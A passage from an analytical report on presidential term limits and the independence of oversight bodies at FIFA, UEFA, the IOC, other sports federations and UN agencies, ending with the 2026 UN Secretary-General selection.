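FIFA does not read the exception that broadly. It counted the 2019–2023 term, even though that term was almost three months short of four years. The exception must therefore depend on completing a predecessor's mandate, which creates a narrower loophole that FairSquare does not discuss in its letter. A president who had used all three terms could have an ally win the next election and resign a month later. The former president could then return for the remaining three years and 11 months, and none of that time would count towards the limit. FIFA's reading does not rule this out, although it would be harder than moving a date because the ally would have to keep his promise to resign and the Congress would have to elect the former president again.

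Sri Lanka's Supreme Court removed the incentive in a similar case. President Chandrika Kumaratunga had called an election a year early, and the court held that she had lost that year of her term. Versteeg and colleagues adjusted the expiry date of her term accordingly.

### Where the challenge stands

FairSquare sent its letter on 13 August 2026. The Review Committee's three members replied on 18 August that they would consider the letter's points "in due time", according to FairSquare's *Reboot campaign calls on FIFA member associations to declare Infantino ineligible* (2026). On 30 October FairSquare wrote to the member associations, urging them to act themselves.

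It also cited Malte Frank, a lawyer who considered the 2022 decision "most likely void". Swiss law gives members only a month to contest a resolution that is merely unlawful, but they can contest a void one at any time. If Frank is right, members can still contest the decision after nearly four years without a challenge.

In a letter on 19 October, reported by Le Monde, UEFA's general secretary, Theodore Theodoridis, questioned the independence of Bruno Chiomento, who chairs both the electoral committee and the Review Committee's parent committee. He asked whether FIFA was considering replacing Chiomento with his deputy for the election.

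By late November the electoral committee had published no ruling on Infantino's eligibility. An appeal to CAS would not automatically suspend the committee's decision, although CAS could order a suspension. Infantino might therefore win in March while CAS was still considering whether he was eligible to stand.

Infantino's opponents have given the challenge surprisingly little support. In a statement published by FairSquare (2026), Maduro called it an opportunity for them to show that they wanted more than to remove one man. They might be holding back for a tactical reason, since beating Infantino in a vote would be more convincing than disqualifying him, but UEFA also has a more embarrassing reason.

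### UEFA, the IOC and the chess federation

Aleksander Čeferin became UEFA president in September 2016, after Michel Platini left partway through a term. UEFA adopted its own three-term limit in 2017, and Čeferin won again in 2019 and 2023, which put him in almost the same position as Infantino. In February 2024 UEFA's Congress approved an amendment that excludes terms begun before July 2017 from the limit. It would allow Čeferin to stand in 2027 and stay until 2031, for a total of more than 14 years.

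Zvonimir Boban, UEFA's chief of football, had resigned in protest at the proposal, but the English association was the only one to vote against it. After the vote, Čeferin announced that he had decided months earlier not to stand in 2027. If so, he had let UEFA's members fight over an option he did not intend to use. The amendment remained in place.

UEFA argued that a rule adopted in 2017 should not apply to a term that had already begun. The principle is respectable, and the Twenty-second Amendment similarly exempted Harry Truman, the president at the time. But Truman's exemption was in the amendment before anyone voted on it, whereas UEFA added its exemption seven years after adopting the rule, when it was clear who would benefit. UEFA did ask its Congress to approve the change, which FIFA has not done.

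The IOC made a similar change to its age limit under Juan Antonio Samaranch. Members had to retire at 75, but the Session raised the limit to 80 shortly before Samaranch turned 75 in July 1995. He won another term in 1997 and stayed until the day before he turned 81. The change covered all members, so the older ones could vote to extend their own membership along with his presidency.

The 1999 reforms limited later presidents to 12 years. Jacques Rogge, who followed Samaranch, left in 2013 after serving all 12, and Thomas Bach was due to do the same in 2025. At the Session in Mumbai in October 2023, Mustapha Berraf of Algeria proposed changing the Charter so that Bach could stay longer, and several other members supported him. Bach replied that he was loyal to the Charter, but he did not immediately rule out staying. In August 2024, at the close of the Paris Games, he told members that he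 would not seek another term.

The proposal never came to a vote, so no one can know whether members would have kept the limit. Amending the Charter takes two-thirds of the votes cast, and by then most of the members had probably joined under Bach. The limit survived at least partly because he chose not to pursue the change. The clear 12-year maximum still made a difference, since Bach could have stayed only by asking members to change the rule openly, while Infantino needed only one sentence at the end of a press release.

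The chess federation, FIDE, adopted a two-term limit after Kirsan Ilyumzhinov's 23-year presidency ended in 2018. Its General Assembly then relaxed the limit before it could stop his successor, Arkady Dvorkovich, from standing again in 2026. Maduro writes that sports bodies either circumvent term limits or eliminate them when they become inconvenient. Rogge and Bach left on time, but the other cases support this claim.

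### How to write a stronger limit

A limit should count time served as well as terms. Twelve years is 4,383 days, and Infantino will have served 4,038 on the day of the Rabat election. Under a cap on days, he would have 345 left, whether or not his first three years counted as a term. The rule also has to cover leaders who would reach the cap in the middle of a term. It could bar them from running if they don't have enough days left for a full term, or let them win and leave early. Barring them is simpler and avoids an extra election, but some leaders would then serve well under 12 years.

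Partial terms should count too, including any time as acting head. But if every partial term used up one of the three allowed, someone who stepped in for 100 days could serve only a little over eight years altogether. A threshold like the American one avoids this, provided the rule states it in advance and the days still count towards the overall cap. The cap would also prevent a former president from returning when an ally resigns, because the former president would have no days left.

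No sitting leader should benefit from an amendment that extends time in office. If the members decided that three terms were too few, the change would apply only to the next president. They would lose little, since the argument for longer tenure is as good for a successor as for the incumbent. Any repeal of this rule must also take effect only under the next president, or a leader could have the members repeal the rule at one Congress and the limit at the next. Under this rule, neither UEFA's amendment nor FIDE's could have helped the person in office, and Samaranch would have had to retire at 75.

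A term limit can bar a leader permanently or allow a later return. *Constitutional End Games* (Dixon and Landau, 2020) argues that would-be authoritarian presidents are more likely to obey a limit that lets them return later. While they are away, other politicians have time to build support. FIFA's limit applies whether or not the terms are consecutive, so it gives a president no such reason to obey. But a right of return also makes it more attractive to install a placeholder, and the head of an international body might keep control through the staff and committees he had appointed. Requiring an absence of two full terms would give a successor more time to replace those appointees.

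Finally, someone outside the organisation has to interpret the limit. The record of national courts suggests that independence matters more than legal expertise, because judges who owe their seats to a president tend to rule in his favour. The interpreter could be a panel that the leadership neither appoints nor pays, and that must publish its reasons. Any member should be able to request a ruling and receive it before nominations open. At FIFA, such a ruling would have settled Infantino's eligibility before more than 200 associations sent him letters of support, and possible successors would have known whether they were running for a vacant post.

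## Ethics committees and auditors appointed by the leadership they oversee

Many international bodies let their leaders help choose the members of ethics committees, audit committees and eligibility panels that are meant to be independent of those leaders. At FIFA, the officials who check whether Infantino may stand again hold their posts because the Council, which he chairs, proposed them to the Congress.

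### What a watchdog's independence consists of

The December 2022 edition of FIFA's Governance Regulations requires members of these committees to act "entirely independently but always in the interests of FIFA". This requirement has little effect unless other rules protect a member who finds against the president.

| Question | FIFA's answer | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints? | The Council proposes, the Congress elects | Leaders choose people who won't trouble them |
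| For how long? | Four years, renewable | Members who want another term avoid offending those who nominate them |
| Who can dismiss? | The Congress, at any time | A majority that dislikes a ruling removes whoever made it |
| Who pays? | FIFA, which also lends staff | Leaders starve the committee of money or people |
| Who can start a case? | The ethics investigators, at their discretion | Complaints lead nowhere |
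| Who publishes the findings? | Mostly the committee, under confidentiality rules | Outsiders can't tell a weak complaint from a buried one |

Strength in one of these doesn't make up for weakness in another. An investigator with a secure post and a large budget achieves little if somebody else decides which findings are published.

Under FIFA's rules, neither a committee's chair nor the chair's close family may have held another official post in football during the previous four years or had large business dealings with a football body. The rules don't exclude people who work for governments.

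Outside auditors check whether an organisation recorded and authorised its payments, not whether the recipients deserved them. In June 2016 FIFA's lawyers disclosed that Blatter and two senior colleagues had received more than 79 million Swiss francs in pay rises, bonuses and other incentives over five years. The accounting firm KPMG had audited FIFA throughout that period. Senior officials had signed the contracts, so the payments would have looked authorised to an auditor.

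### The Garcia report and the bans on Blatter and Platini

In 2012 FIFA split its Ethics Committee into an investigatory chamber, which acts as prosecutor, and an adjudicatory chamber, which acts as judge. Michael Garcia, a former US federal prosecutor, led the investigators, and Hans-Joachim Eckert, a German judge, led the adjudicators.

Garcia examined the bidding for the 2018 and 2022 World Cups, which FIFA had awarded to Russia and Qatar. He delivered a report of more than 400 pages in September 2014. In November Eckert published a 42-page summary, which found no grounds for reopening the decision. Within hours Garcia protested that the summary misrepresented his facts and conclusions. FIFA's appeal committee refused to hear his complaint, saying that a summary was not a decision. He resigned the next day.

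FIFA released the full report in June 2017, after the German newspaper *Bild* had obtained a copy. It contained many embarrassing details about the bidders but no proof that bribes had decided the vote, so Eckert's main conclusion was at least defensible. The dispute was between two watchdogs, and nothing shows that Blatter dictated the summary. But for two and a half years the public couldn't judge whether Garcia or Eckert was right, because Garcia had no power to publish his report.

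Cornel Borbély, a Swiss lawyer who had been Garcia's deputy, took over the investigations. In October 2015 the committee suspended Blatter and Michel Platini, and in December it made its boldest decision, banning both men from football for eight years. The case concerned two million Swiss francs that FIFA had paid Platini in 2011, supposedly for advice he had given Blatter about a decade earlier. Appeals reduced the bans to six years for Blatter and four for Platini, and Swiss criminal courts later acquitted both men.

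A committee whose members FIFA had chosen banned FIFA's president, Sepp Blatter. However, Blatter had already announced that he would step down, and Swiss prosecutors had opened a case against him two weeks before the suspension, so he had lost most of his power to retaliate by the time the committee acted.

### The 2016 reforms and Scala's resignation

The reforms of February 2016 limited the president's terms and separated political from executive work. A new Council would set strategy, and the general secretariat would run the business. FIFA would also publish what it paid its top officials and set up the Review Committee. The number of standing committees fell from 26 to nine, though FIFA (2024) has since defended the increase to 35.

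Three months later, the Congress in Mexico City weakened the independent committees by authorising the Council to fill vacancies on them until the next Congress and "to dismiss any office holder of these committees", as quoted in Inside World Football's *Scala quits FIFA as Infantino hammers through an end to ‘independent’ ethics*. The resolution passed by 186 votes to one, according to Arab News' *FIFA reformer Scala quits over loss of independence* (2016).

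Domenico Scala, the Swiss businessman who chaired the Audit and Compliance Committee, resigned the next day. In a statement quoted in Inquirer's *FIFA audit chairman Scala resigns in protest at Infantino*, he argued that the Council could now block an investigation by dismissing the people in charge, or just by threatening to. He wrote that the oversight bodies were "in danger of becoming auxiliary agents of those whom they should actually supervise".

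FIFA (2016) replied that Scala had misunderstood. It said the Council needed to fill vacancies on the new committees before the next Congress and to quickly remove members who had breached their obligations. The vacancies were real, but they justified only the power to appoint. The power to dismiss was much wider than FIFA described, because the resolution didn't require a breach or a hearing.

Scala had also been involved in setting Infantino's salary, which the two sides had not yet settled. This may have given Scala a grievance, and it gave Infantino a reason to welcome Scala's departure, but neither changes what the resolution allowed.

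### The replacements of 2017

The Council's power to dismiss lapsed at the Congress of May 2017, but the Council didn't need it to replace Borbély and Eckert. Meeting in Bahrain two days before the Congress, it left both men off its list of nominees. They called the decision "clearly politically motivated" in a statement quoted by the Associated Press (2017). Borbély told reporters that several hundred cases were still open, and the departing officials warned that these would stall while their successors learned how FIFA worked (Sports Illustrated, 2017).

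María Claudia Rojas of Colombia succeeded Borbély. Eckert's successor, Vassilios Skouris, had been president of the European Court of Justice for 12 years and was not obviously beholden to FIFA's leadership. FIFA (2017) described the nominees as recognised experts who better reflected "geographic and gender diversity". As Business Standard reports, FIFA put the candidates to the Congress as a single list, so a delegate who wanted to keep Borbély could only reject the whole list.

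The list also dropped Maduro, whom Infantino had recruited about a year earlier. Four months after leaving, Maduro described his time at FIFA to the British House of Commons' Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2017).

The best-known episode concerned Vitaly Mutko, a deputy prime minister of Russia, who wanted another term on the FIFA Council a year before Russia hosted the World Cup. FIFA's ethics code forbids government interference, and Maduro thought that a serving minister on the Council plainly breached it. In January 2017 he told Infantino that his committee would write to Mutko about the problem. Maduro said that Infantino did not ask him to drop the matter but expressed concern about its effect on the World Cup. FIFA's secretary general, Fatma Samoura, asked Maduro to delay the letter until after she had visited Russia, and he agreed.

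Samoura later flew to Brussels to see Maduro, bringing the new chair of the Audit and Compliance Committee. The chair had called from the airport to say that he was uncomfortable about the trip but that the president had asked him to go. By Maduro's account, Samoura told him that Maduro's committee had to find a way to declare Mutko eligible, or the World Cup would be a disaster and Infantino's presidency would be in question. The committee excluded Mutko anyway. Infantino then objected by email that it was applying the rule retroactively. The committee replied that the rule was old and that FIFA had never enforced it.

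If this account is accurate, the separation of political from executive work had failed within a year. The chief executive had delivered a political message for the president, accompanied by the head of another supposedly independent committee.

FIFA rejected that interpretation. In a statement quoted in FourFourTwo's *Maduro Mutko claims dismissed by FIFA*, it said that contact between the administration and the committees was "logical and even desirable", that Maduro had sometimes sought advice himself, and that FIFA had always respected the committees' decisions. FIFA thus defended the contacts as normal without denying that they happened. It has a point about respecting decisions, since Mutko stayed excluded.

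FIFA also said in 2024 that nobody had sacked Maduro. His one-year mandate had expired, and the Congress, in which the president has no vote, chose Mukul Mudgal instead. This is formally correct, but the president could still influence the choice by helping to decide which names reached the ballot. By FIFA's own account in 2017, the Council had unanimously agreed the list that the Congress voted on.

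Maduro did not blame his removal on the Mutko case alone. He said that Infantino had generally not tried to influence his other decisions, and that a wider group of people had reasons to want him gone. His committee supervised elections in the confederations. When it told the Asian confederation to let women stand for more than the one seat reserved for them, the head of the confederation's electoral commission answered that "all positions have already been agreed and negotiated". FIFA consulted all six confederations about the new committee members, so the organisations he had annoyed helped decide whether he stayed. Maduro believed that Infantino had to choose between protecting him and keeping their support.

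Three more members of the Governance Committee resigned as a result, including Navi Pillay, a former UN human rights commissioner, and the committee no longer met its own requirement that half its members be independent. According to a press report cited by Maduro, FIFA answered that the chair could ask a member who was not independent to abstain. Maduro pointed out that this would let the chair determine the result by choosing who abstained.

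Borbély had been willing to give evidence in London too. FIFA refused to release him from his confidentiality agreement and suggested that testifying might be a crime. The refusal came from the secretary general, although one would expect the Ethics Committee to interpret the ethics code.

Maduro proposes giving watchdogs non-renewable terms, so that they have nothing to gain from pleasing anybody. The terms also need to be long, because a single non-renewable year would have removed him just as surely, and they should end at different times. FIFA's Council replaced a majority with one list, but if nine members served nine years each and one left every year, a hostile leadership would need five years to do the same.

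### Complaints against Infantino

The Ethics Committee has considered Infantino's conduct several times. In 2016 it looked into private flights, appointments and expenses that included mattresses and a tuxedo, and cleared him. FIFA published his statement welcoming the result. Borbély and Eckert led the committee at the time, which counts against the theory that he later dropped them for pursuing him.

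Weiler, who had served on the committee with Maduro, complained in 2017 about the pressure over Mutko. He told FairSquare (2025) that nothing followed. In 2021 the committee cleared Infantino over his meetings with Michael Lauber, then Switzerland's attorney general.

FairSquare filed its own complaint on 8 December 2025, three days after Infantino had given Donald Trump a new FIFA Peace Prize. Its *Complaint to the FIFA Ethics Committee regarding FIFA President Gianni Infantino* (2025) lists four public statements in support of Trump. In one, Infantino told a business forum that "we should all support what he's doing". The ethics code requires officials to remain politically neutral and provides for a fine and a ban of up to two years, or longer for repeated breaches. FairSquare also wanted the committee to find out who had created the prize, because the Statutes make the Council responsible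 for FIFA's policies and values, and the Council's published agenda didn't mention the prize.

FairSquare accepts that a FIFA president has to get on with the leader of a country hosting the World Cup, but says Infantino went well beyond diplomacy. It cites a 2023 ruling in which CAS interpreted the neutrality rule as forbidding all public political statements. Under that interpretation, his conduct would be hard to defend.

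The committee acknowledged the complaint on 12 December. Nine months later it had told FairSquare nothing more, according to FairSquare's *Reboot campaign submits biggest ever complaint to FIFA Ethics Committee*. That announcement introduced a second complaint, signed by more than 100,000 people. *Infantino pressure builds as ethics and EU challenges converge* (Brown, 2026) reports that the second complaint covers eight incidents, including the FIFA Forward Enterprise plan and the case of Folarin Balogun, an American forward whose suspension FIFA lifted during the World Cup after Trump intervened. FairSquare now alleges abuse of power and breach of fiduciary duty as well.

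The committee's investigations are confidential, so its silence doesn't prove that it has done nothing. FIFA's code gives nobody the right to have a case opened, and FairSquare is a campaign group with no standing in football. The Norwegian association is harder to ignore. In October 2026 it filed an ethics complaint about the prize, the Balogun decision and the investment plan, and asked the Governance, Audit and Compliance Committee to examine whether FIFA's internal controls had worked (Brown, 2026, *Norwegian FA challenges FIFA leadership with twin committee filings*).

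Martin Ngoga, who chaired the investigatory chamber when FairSquare first complained, was also Rwanda's ambassador to the United Nations. The video that FIFA played at the prize-giving credited Trump with peace between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo. Ngoga may be fair-minded, but he would have to decide whether it was improper to praise a foreign president for a settlement involving Ngoga's own government. FIFA's independence criteria don't prevent this because they cover only football and business ties, though by the logic that excluded Mutko, they probably should.

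Antoine Duval, a legal scholar whose work FairSquare cites, found that the investigators received 174 cases in 2020–21, compared with 31 in 2011. He considers the committee a real force in football but also a "black box", because outsiders can't see why it pursues some cases and abandons others.

The IOC's ethics body also had jurisdiction over Infantino, who has been an IOC member since 2020. *FIFA's Infantino targeted by complaint to Olympic ethics body after Trump lobbying* (Dunbar, 2026) quotes Coventry as saying that the IOC would look into any complaint about the Balogun affair. FairSquare announced a complaint the next day. *IOC Refuses To Investigate Infantino Over Trump Red-Card Intervention* (Acho, 2026) reports that later in July the IOC declined to open an ethics case.

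### Weightlifting and athletics

FIFA had formal oversight bodies that sometimes acted, but Tamás Aján faced almost no internal check at the International Weightlifting Federation. He became its general secretary in 1976 and its president in 2000. In January 2020 the German broadcaster ARD accused him of financial misconduct and of covering up doping, and the federation hired Richard McLaren, a Canadian law professor, to investigate.

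McLaren reported in June 2020 that he could not account for $10.4 million. Aján had collected doping fines and other payments in cash and controlled the bank accounts. The board had seen too few of the records to question him. McLaren also found 40 hidden positive doping tests and evidence of vote-buying at the federation's elections. Aján, who had resigned in April, denied wrongdoing. CAS banned him from sport for life in 2022 over the doping cases.

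McLaren, an outsider with access to the records, found in a few months what the federation's board had missed for years. But his appointment ended with his report, and the old board remained. In October 2020 it removed Ursula Papandrea, the acting president who had backed the investigation.

The leaders of the international athletics federation corrupted its anti-doping department. In September 2020 a Paris court convicted Lamine Diack, the federation's former president, of corruption and breach of trust. Russian athletes suspected of doping had paid about €3.45 million to have their cases delayed or hidden. The court sentenced Diack to four years in prison, two of them suspended, and fined him €500,000. He appealed, and died in 2021. The court also convicted Gabriel Dollé, who had run the anti-doping department. Dollé had reported to the federation's leaders, so everyone with the power to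 stop the scheme was part of it.

Under Sebastian Coe, Diack's successor, the federation took this work away from its headquarters staff. The Athletics Integrity Unit opened in April 2017 with its own mostly independent board and full-time investigators. The board, not the president, chooses the head of the unit. The unit can open cases itself, and a separate tribunal decides them. The unit publishes charges and provisional suspensions while cases are pending, so a complainant can see whether a doping case has progressed, which FairSquare could not do at FIFA.

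The federation's constitution establishes the unit, which gives it further protection because the Council can't abolish it alone. World Athletics still provides most of the unit's money. Permanent staff probably matter as much as any formal rule. Two young lawyers from FIFA's administration helped Maduro, and he praised them, but they worked for the organisation his committee was meant to check.

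Most of the unit's cases involve athletes, who don't elect the president. It has also charged officials, including the head of the Russian federation in 2019 for obstructing an investigation, but Russia was already suspended and had few allies. The unit has not yet had to charge a sitting president of World Athletics, whereas FIFA's Ethics Committee, despite its weaknesses, has banned a president who was still formally in office.

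### What governance indices measure

Several organisations score sports bodies on their governance, hoping that a bad ranking will embarrass them into reform. Play the Game, a Danish initiative that campaigns for better sports governance, publishes the Sports Governance Observer. The 2015 edition, by the political scientist Arnout Geeraert, rated 35 Olympic federations on 36 indicators covering transparency, democracy, checks and balances, and solidarity. FIFA came second with about 68 per cent, while the average was 45. The results appeared in October 2015, the month the Ethics Committee suspended FIFA's president.

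FIFA did well because it published its accounts, had written rules and had divided its ethics body into two chambers, which most federations had not. These were real merits, and the two chambers soon proved useful, but corruption at FIFA had grown while they were in place. A 2018 edition examined five federations in much more detail, using about 300 indicators, and FIFA again came out ahead.

The Association of Summer Olympic International Federations (ASOIF) reviews its own members. Each federation scores itself from 0 to 4 on 50 indicators, and a consultancy checks the answers against published evidence and adjusts them. FIFA has ranked near the top. This method is cheap and gets federations to take part, but ASOIF belongs to the federations it grades.

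Adding up points hides the weaknesses that matter most. ASOIF's system has 50 indicators worth up to 4 points each, for a maximum of 200. If three of them dealt with the independence of the ethics body, a federation could score zero on all three and still get 188 points, or 94 per cent. A leader who controls the ethics body can ignore many of the other rules, so a low score on its independence should cap the total.

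Indices also mostly record whether a rule exists. On an indicator for having an ethics committee with outside members, FIFA would have scored the same immediately before and after it replaced Borbély, Eckert and Maduro. No published test shows whether high scores predict better conduct, and such a test would be difficult with a few dozen federations and no reliable count of undetected misconduct. FIFA's second place in 2015 is only one case, but it is a strong reason for caution about relying on the rankings.

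Measures of a committee's behaviour would be more informative, such as how long it takes to answer a complaint, how often it gives reasons for closing a case, and how many members lose their posts after ruling against the leadership. Researchers can't calculate most of these measures today because the committees keep the information confidential, so an index could start by giving points for releasing it.

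## Long-serving heads of UN agencies

From the 1970s to the 1990s, several heads of UN agencies gained much the same hold over the governments that elected them as Havelange had over football associations and Samaranch had over IOC members. Governments were slow to respond, although they should have been harder to win over, because they have their own auditors and diplomats and fund the agencies instead of depending on them for grants.

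### Amadou-Mahtar M'Bow at UNESCO

Amadou-Mahtar M'Bow, a former education minister of Senegal, became director-general of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, in 1974. In December 1983 the United States, which paid a quarter of the members' dues, announced that it would leave a year later. It complained of political bias, poor management and unrestrained budget growth. Two congressional committees then asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, to examine how M'Bow ran the agency.

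GAO's *Improvements Needed In UNESCO’S Management, Personnel, Financial, And Budgeting Practices* (1984) describes how UNESCO's head, M'Bow, decided almost everything himself. He approved every employee contract extension, 480 to 600 a year, and granted 359 promotions in 1983. The post of deputy was vacant for nearly three years. M'Bow told GAO that his staff avoided decisions and wanted him to make them. Some officials agreed, while others said nobody tried to make decisions because he wanted to keep all the authority.

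He also approved every request from member states for money from two funds that paid for projects outside the regular programme. The larger fund gave out $15 million in three years, an average of about $93,000 for each of the 161 members. That amount would hardly sway a large government, but it could matter to a small education ministry, especially as UNESCO asked for little proof of how recipients spent their grants.

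Some of the money went to people who were supposed to supervise M'Bow. The smaller fund paid more than $166,000 towards the travel of delegates to the General Conference, UNESCO's assembly, and $17,800 to a member of its Executive Board. M'Bow at first refused the second payment, which appeared to break the Board's rules, but approved it after the Board's secretary told him that the chairman was in favour. The Board also failed to follow up recommendations that outside auditors repeated year after year.

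Britain and Singapore left in 1985. UNESCO's regular budget shrank by 14.3 per cent a year in real terms in 1986–87, according to GAO's *UNESCO Status of Improvements in Management, Personnel, Financial, and Budgeting Practices* (1992). But M'Bow remained in office, and the states that had left could no longer vote on his future.

M'Bow had said that he would not seek a third term, according to The Press' *A new U.N.E.S.C.O. head* (1987), an editorial in a New Zealand newspaper, but he entered the race in 1987. A nomination needed 26 votes on the 50-member Board. Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987) reported that M'Bow led the first ballot by 18 votes to 16 over Pakistan's foreign minister, Sahabzada Yaqub Khan. Yaqub Khan later withdrew for the sake of African-Asian solidarity, which should have helped M'Bow, but M'Bow's opponents united behind Federico Mayor, a Spanish biochemist who had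 entered late.

M'Bow got 23 votes on the third ballot, three short of a majority. On the fourth he got 21 and Mayor 19, the Los Angeles Times reported. African states got the final ballot delayed by a day, but M'Bow then withdrew, and the Board nominated Mayor by 30 votes to 20.

JTA's *Even Nominee's Backers Say UNESCO Needs More Than Moderate Leader* names seven countries that had said they might leave if M'Bow won again. Four of them, Japan, West Germany, the Netherlands and Australia, paid about a third of the dues at 1990–91 rates (counting the whole of Germany). M'Bow blamed a Western campaign of "blackmail and disinformation", according to the Los Angeles Times. But The Christian Science Monitor's *Renewal at UNESCO* reports strong pressure from Moscow too, and the Soviet bloc did not object to UNESCO's anti-Western slant. The bloc's support for Mayor suggests that money was not the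 whole explanation.

The American withdrawal hurt UNESCO but did not remove its head, M'Bow. The threats to withdraw in 1987 had more effect, because they came from states that were still members and would leave only if M'Bow won. GAO found very little management reform before Mayor's election. Afterwards the Board began to track the auditors' recommendations, which it had always had the power to do. GAO checked 18 of them and found that the secretariat had carried out ten and met three more by other means.

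### Edouard Saouma and Jacques Diouf at the FAO

Edouard Saouma of Lebanon became director-general of the Food and Agriculture Organization in 1976. That year the FAO set up the Technical Cooperation Programme, which pays for small projects out of members' regular dues. Until then, most of its field projects had depended on money from the UN Development Programme and individual donors, over which the director-general had less control. Under the new programme, a government could ask for help with a locust outbreak or a seed laboratory, and Saouma could approve the request without waiting for a donor. The FAO also opened offices in dozens of member countries.

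Both changes had obvious practical merits, and they gave Saouma something to offer agriculture ministries, which often decide how their countries vote at the FAO. In 1987 several of the largest contributors opposed his third term, and the United States was behind with its dues, but he beat Moïse Mensah of Benin. Fewer contributors threatened to leave the FAO than UNESCO, where such threats had worried members that autumn.

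Jacques Diouf of Senegal followed in 1994 and also served three six-year terms. He ran unopposed for the third in 2005. Two years later, an outside evaluation commissioned by the members described an organisation in crisis, with a costly and overcentralised bureaucracy.

In 2009 the members of the Food and Agriculture Organization limited future heads to two successive four-year terms. Diouf was already in his third term, so the reform could at most bar him from a fourth, and he served until the end of 2011. Under the new limit, the 36 years that he and Saouma served between them would have required at least five directors-general. Diouf's successor, José Graziano da Silva of Brazil, left in 2019 after two terms. The present head, Qu Dongyu of China, is due to leave in 2027.

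### Hiroshi Nakajima at the World Health Organization

Hiroshi Nakajima of Japan had led the WHO for less than five years when he sought a second term in January 1993. The United States and many European governments thought him a poor manager and wanted him out. The Executive Board nominated him over Mohammed Abdelmoumène of Algeria, his former deputy, by 18 votes to 13.

WHO's external auditor then examined contracts that the agency had given to Board members or their institutions before the vote. He criticised how WHO had handled some of them but did not establish that the contracts had been used to buy votes. Board members were often senior doctors and scientists whose institutes had good reasons to work with WHO, so a contract could be both useful research and a favour. In May the full assembly confirmed Nakajima by 93 votes to 58, an unusually large vote against a candidate the Board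 had nominated. He served until 1998 and did not seek a third term.

A majority of that Board was only 16 people, so each vote mattered far more than one of FIFA's 211. Large contributors were also on both sides, and a powerful state's money can protect an agency head as well as threaten one. Western diplomats accused Japan, then the second-largest contributor to WHO, of using aid and trade to win over poorer countries.

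### What governments do differently

Technical aid helped these heads win support from member states, roughly as development grants help a FIFA president win support from national associations. Senior posts also helped, because governments like to see their own nationals in them and delegates may hope for one themselves. Regional blocs could vote together, as African states tried to do for M'Bow and as football's confederations do now.

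In a UN agency, a government can order its delegate to vote against an agency head who has been generous to the delegate's own ministry, whereas FIFA forbids such outside interference and IOC members may not take such instructions. But the order is hard to enforce in a secret ballot, and a foreign ministry with more urgent concerns may not give one.

Money also flows from the members to the organisation. According to GAO, ten countries paid 71.4 per cent of UNESCO's dues in 1990–91, while 84 countries together paid 1.2 per cent. UNESCO had 163 members with one vote each, so those 84 could have outvoted the rest. Votes and the threat to stop paying were therefore rival sources of power. In 1987 Laura Genero, a US State Department official, wanted to combine them by giving the main contributors a bigger say.

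Governments also have a selfish reason to want a vacancy, since one of their own citizens might fill it. Zahran, Fall and Roman-Morey (2009), writing for the Joint Inspection Unit, the UN system's independent inspectorate, defended term limits largely on this ground in *Selection and Conditions of Service of Executive Heads in the United Nations*. They argued that a maximum of two five-year terms would let the top jobs rotate among regions and between men and women. Rotation, for which FIFA has no comparable custom, is a less lofty argument than preventing abuse of power, but it gives every region waiting its turn a reason to defend the limit.

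### Term limits, hearings and campaign rules

By 2009 most of the agencies that the inspectors studied limited their heads to two successive terms. The FAO and the International Labour Organization adopted their limits that year, after each had given a head a third term. The International Atomic Energy Agency had also given a head a third term but did not adopt a limit, and in 2017 it appointed Yukiya Amano to a third term.

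UNESCO, WHO and the World Intellectual Property Organization already held hearings at which members could question the candidates. The inspectors wanted every agency to hold them. Hearings help a little-known outsider, but they can't do much about votes that governments have already traded.

The inspectors had also heard of candidates and their governments offering delegates gifts, trips, jobs, purchasing contracts and extra donations to the agency. They recommended a ban on offering any of these in return for votes. Such a ban is difficult to enforce, because a donor can say that it would have given the money anyway. WHO adopted a code of conduct for its elections in 2013, but the code is not legally binding. WHO has since changed its election procedure so that the Board proposes up to three candidates and the full assembly chooses among them. Favours to a few Board members are therefore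 no longer enough to decide the result.

Candidates who already work for an agency can use its travel budget and staff to campaign. The inspectors found that only the International Telecommunication Union had a formal rule against this. It puts staff members who stand for elected posts on unpaid leave. The inspectors accepted that an incumbent head could hardly do the same, so the head, who has the most resources to misuse, keeps access to them during the campaign.

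Rules on misconduct had a similar gap. At some agencies the staff rules didn't apply to the head, who was not legally a member of staff, and few agencies had any procedure for investigating their head. Zahran and colleagues recommended that an internal oversight office or the Joint Inspection Unit investigate and report directly to the member states. The Joint Inspection Unit is the safer choice, since the people in an internal office may owe their jobs to the head. Each agency's members could ignore these recommendations.

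### The Secretary-General and the veto

The UN Secretary-General is chosen very differently. The Security Council recommends one candidate to the General Assembly, which has never refused. A recommendation needs nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from Britain, China, France, Russia or the United States. A 1946 resolution provides for a five-year term that can be followed by another, but the veto has limited tenure more reliably. When Kurt Waldheim of Austria sought a third term in 1981, China vetoed him in ballot after ballot until he gave up.

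Boutros Boutros-Ghali of Egypt served only one term as UN secretary-general. In November 1996, 14 members of the Security Council voted to keep him, but the United States vetoed his reappointment. The Clinton administration said he was too slow to reform the UN. He had also quarrelled with the administration over Bosnia, and Congress was holding back American dues. Kofi Annan of Ghana replaced him in January 1997.

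Boutros-Ghali had served only five years and showed no sign of entrenchment. A veto can remove a head who has bought the loyalty of every other member, but it can just as easily remove one whom the others want to keep for good reasons. The Assembly has got around a veto only once, in 1950, after the Soviet Union blocked another term for Trygve Lie of Norway. It extended his current term by three years, but the Soviet Union refused to deal with him, and he resigned before the extension ended.

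António Guterres finishes his second term on 31 December 2026, and the Security Council has still not agreed on a successor. Candidates had to publish a vision statement, disclose how they paid for their campaigns and take part in webcast dialogues with UN member states, according to the United Nations' *Selection and Appointment of the Next Secretary-General*. The Council votes in secret. In its straw polls, members "encourage" or "discourage" each candidate or express no opinion, and permanent members can use ballots of a different colour. ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) reports the results of the tenth poll, on 30 November, for four of the eight candidates.

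| Candidate | Encourage | Discourage | Discouraging votes from permanent members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebeca Grynspan (Costa Rica) | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Lana Nusseibeh (United Arab Emirates) | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Carolyn Rodrigues Birkett (Guyana) | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Rafael Grossi (Argentina) | 7 | 8 | 3 |

Grynspan has two more votes than she needs and would win if there were no veto. Nusseibeh is one vote short and faces one possible veto. Three permanent members had discouraged Nusseibeh only ten days earlier, so positions can shift quickly. On 5 December the Council was still voting on the same eight candidates, according to Global Issues' *‘Paralysed’ Security Council stalls UN chief election* (2026).

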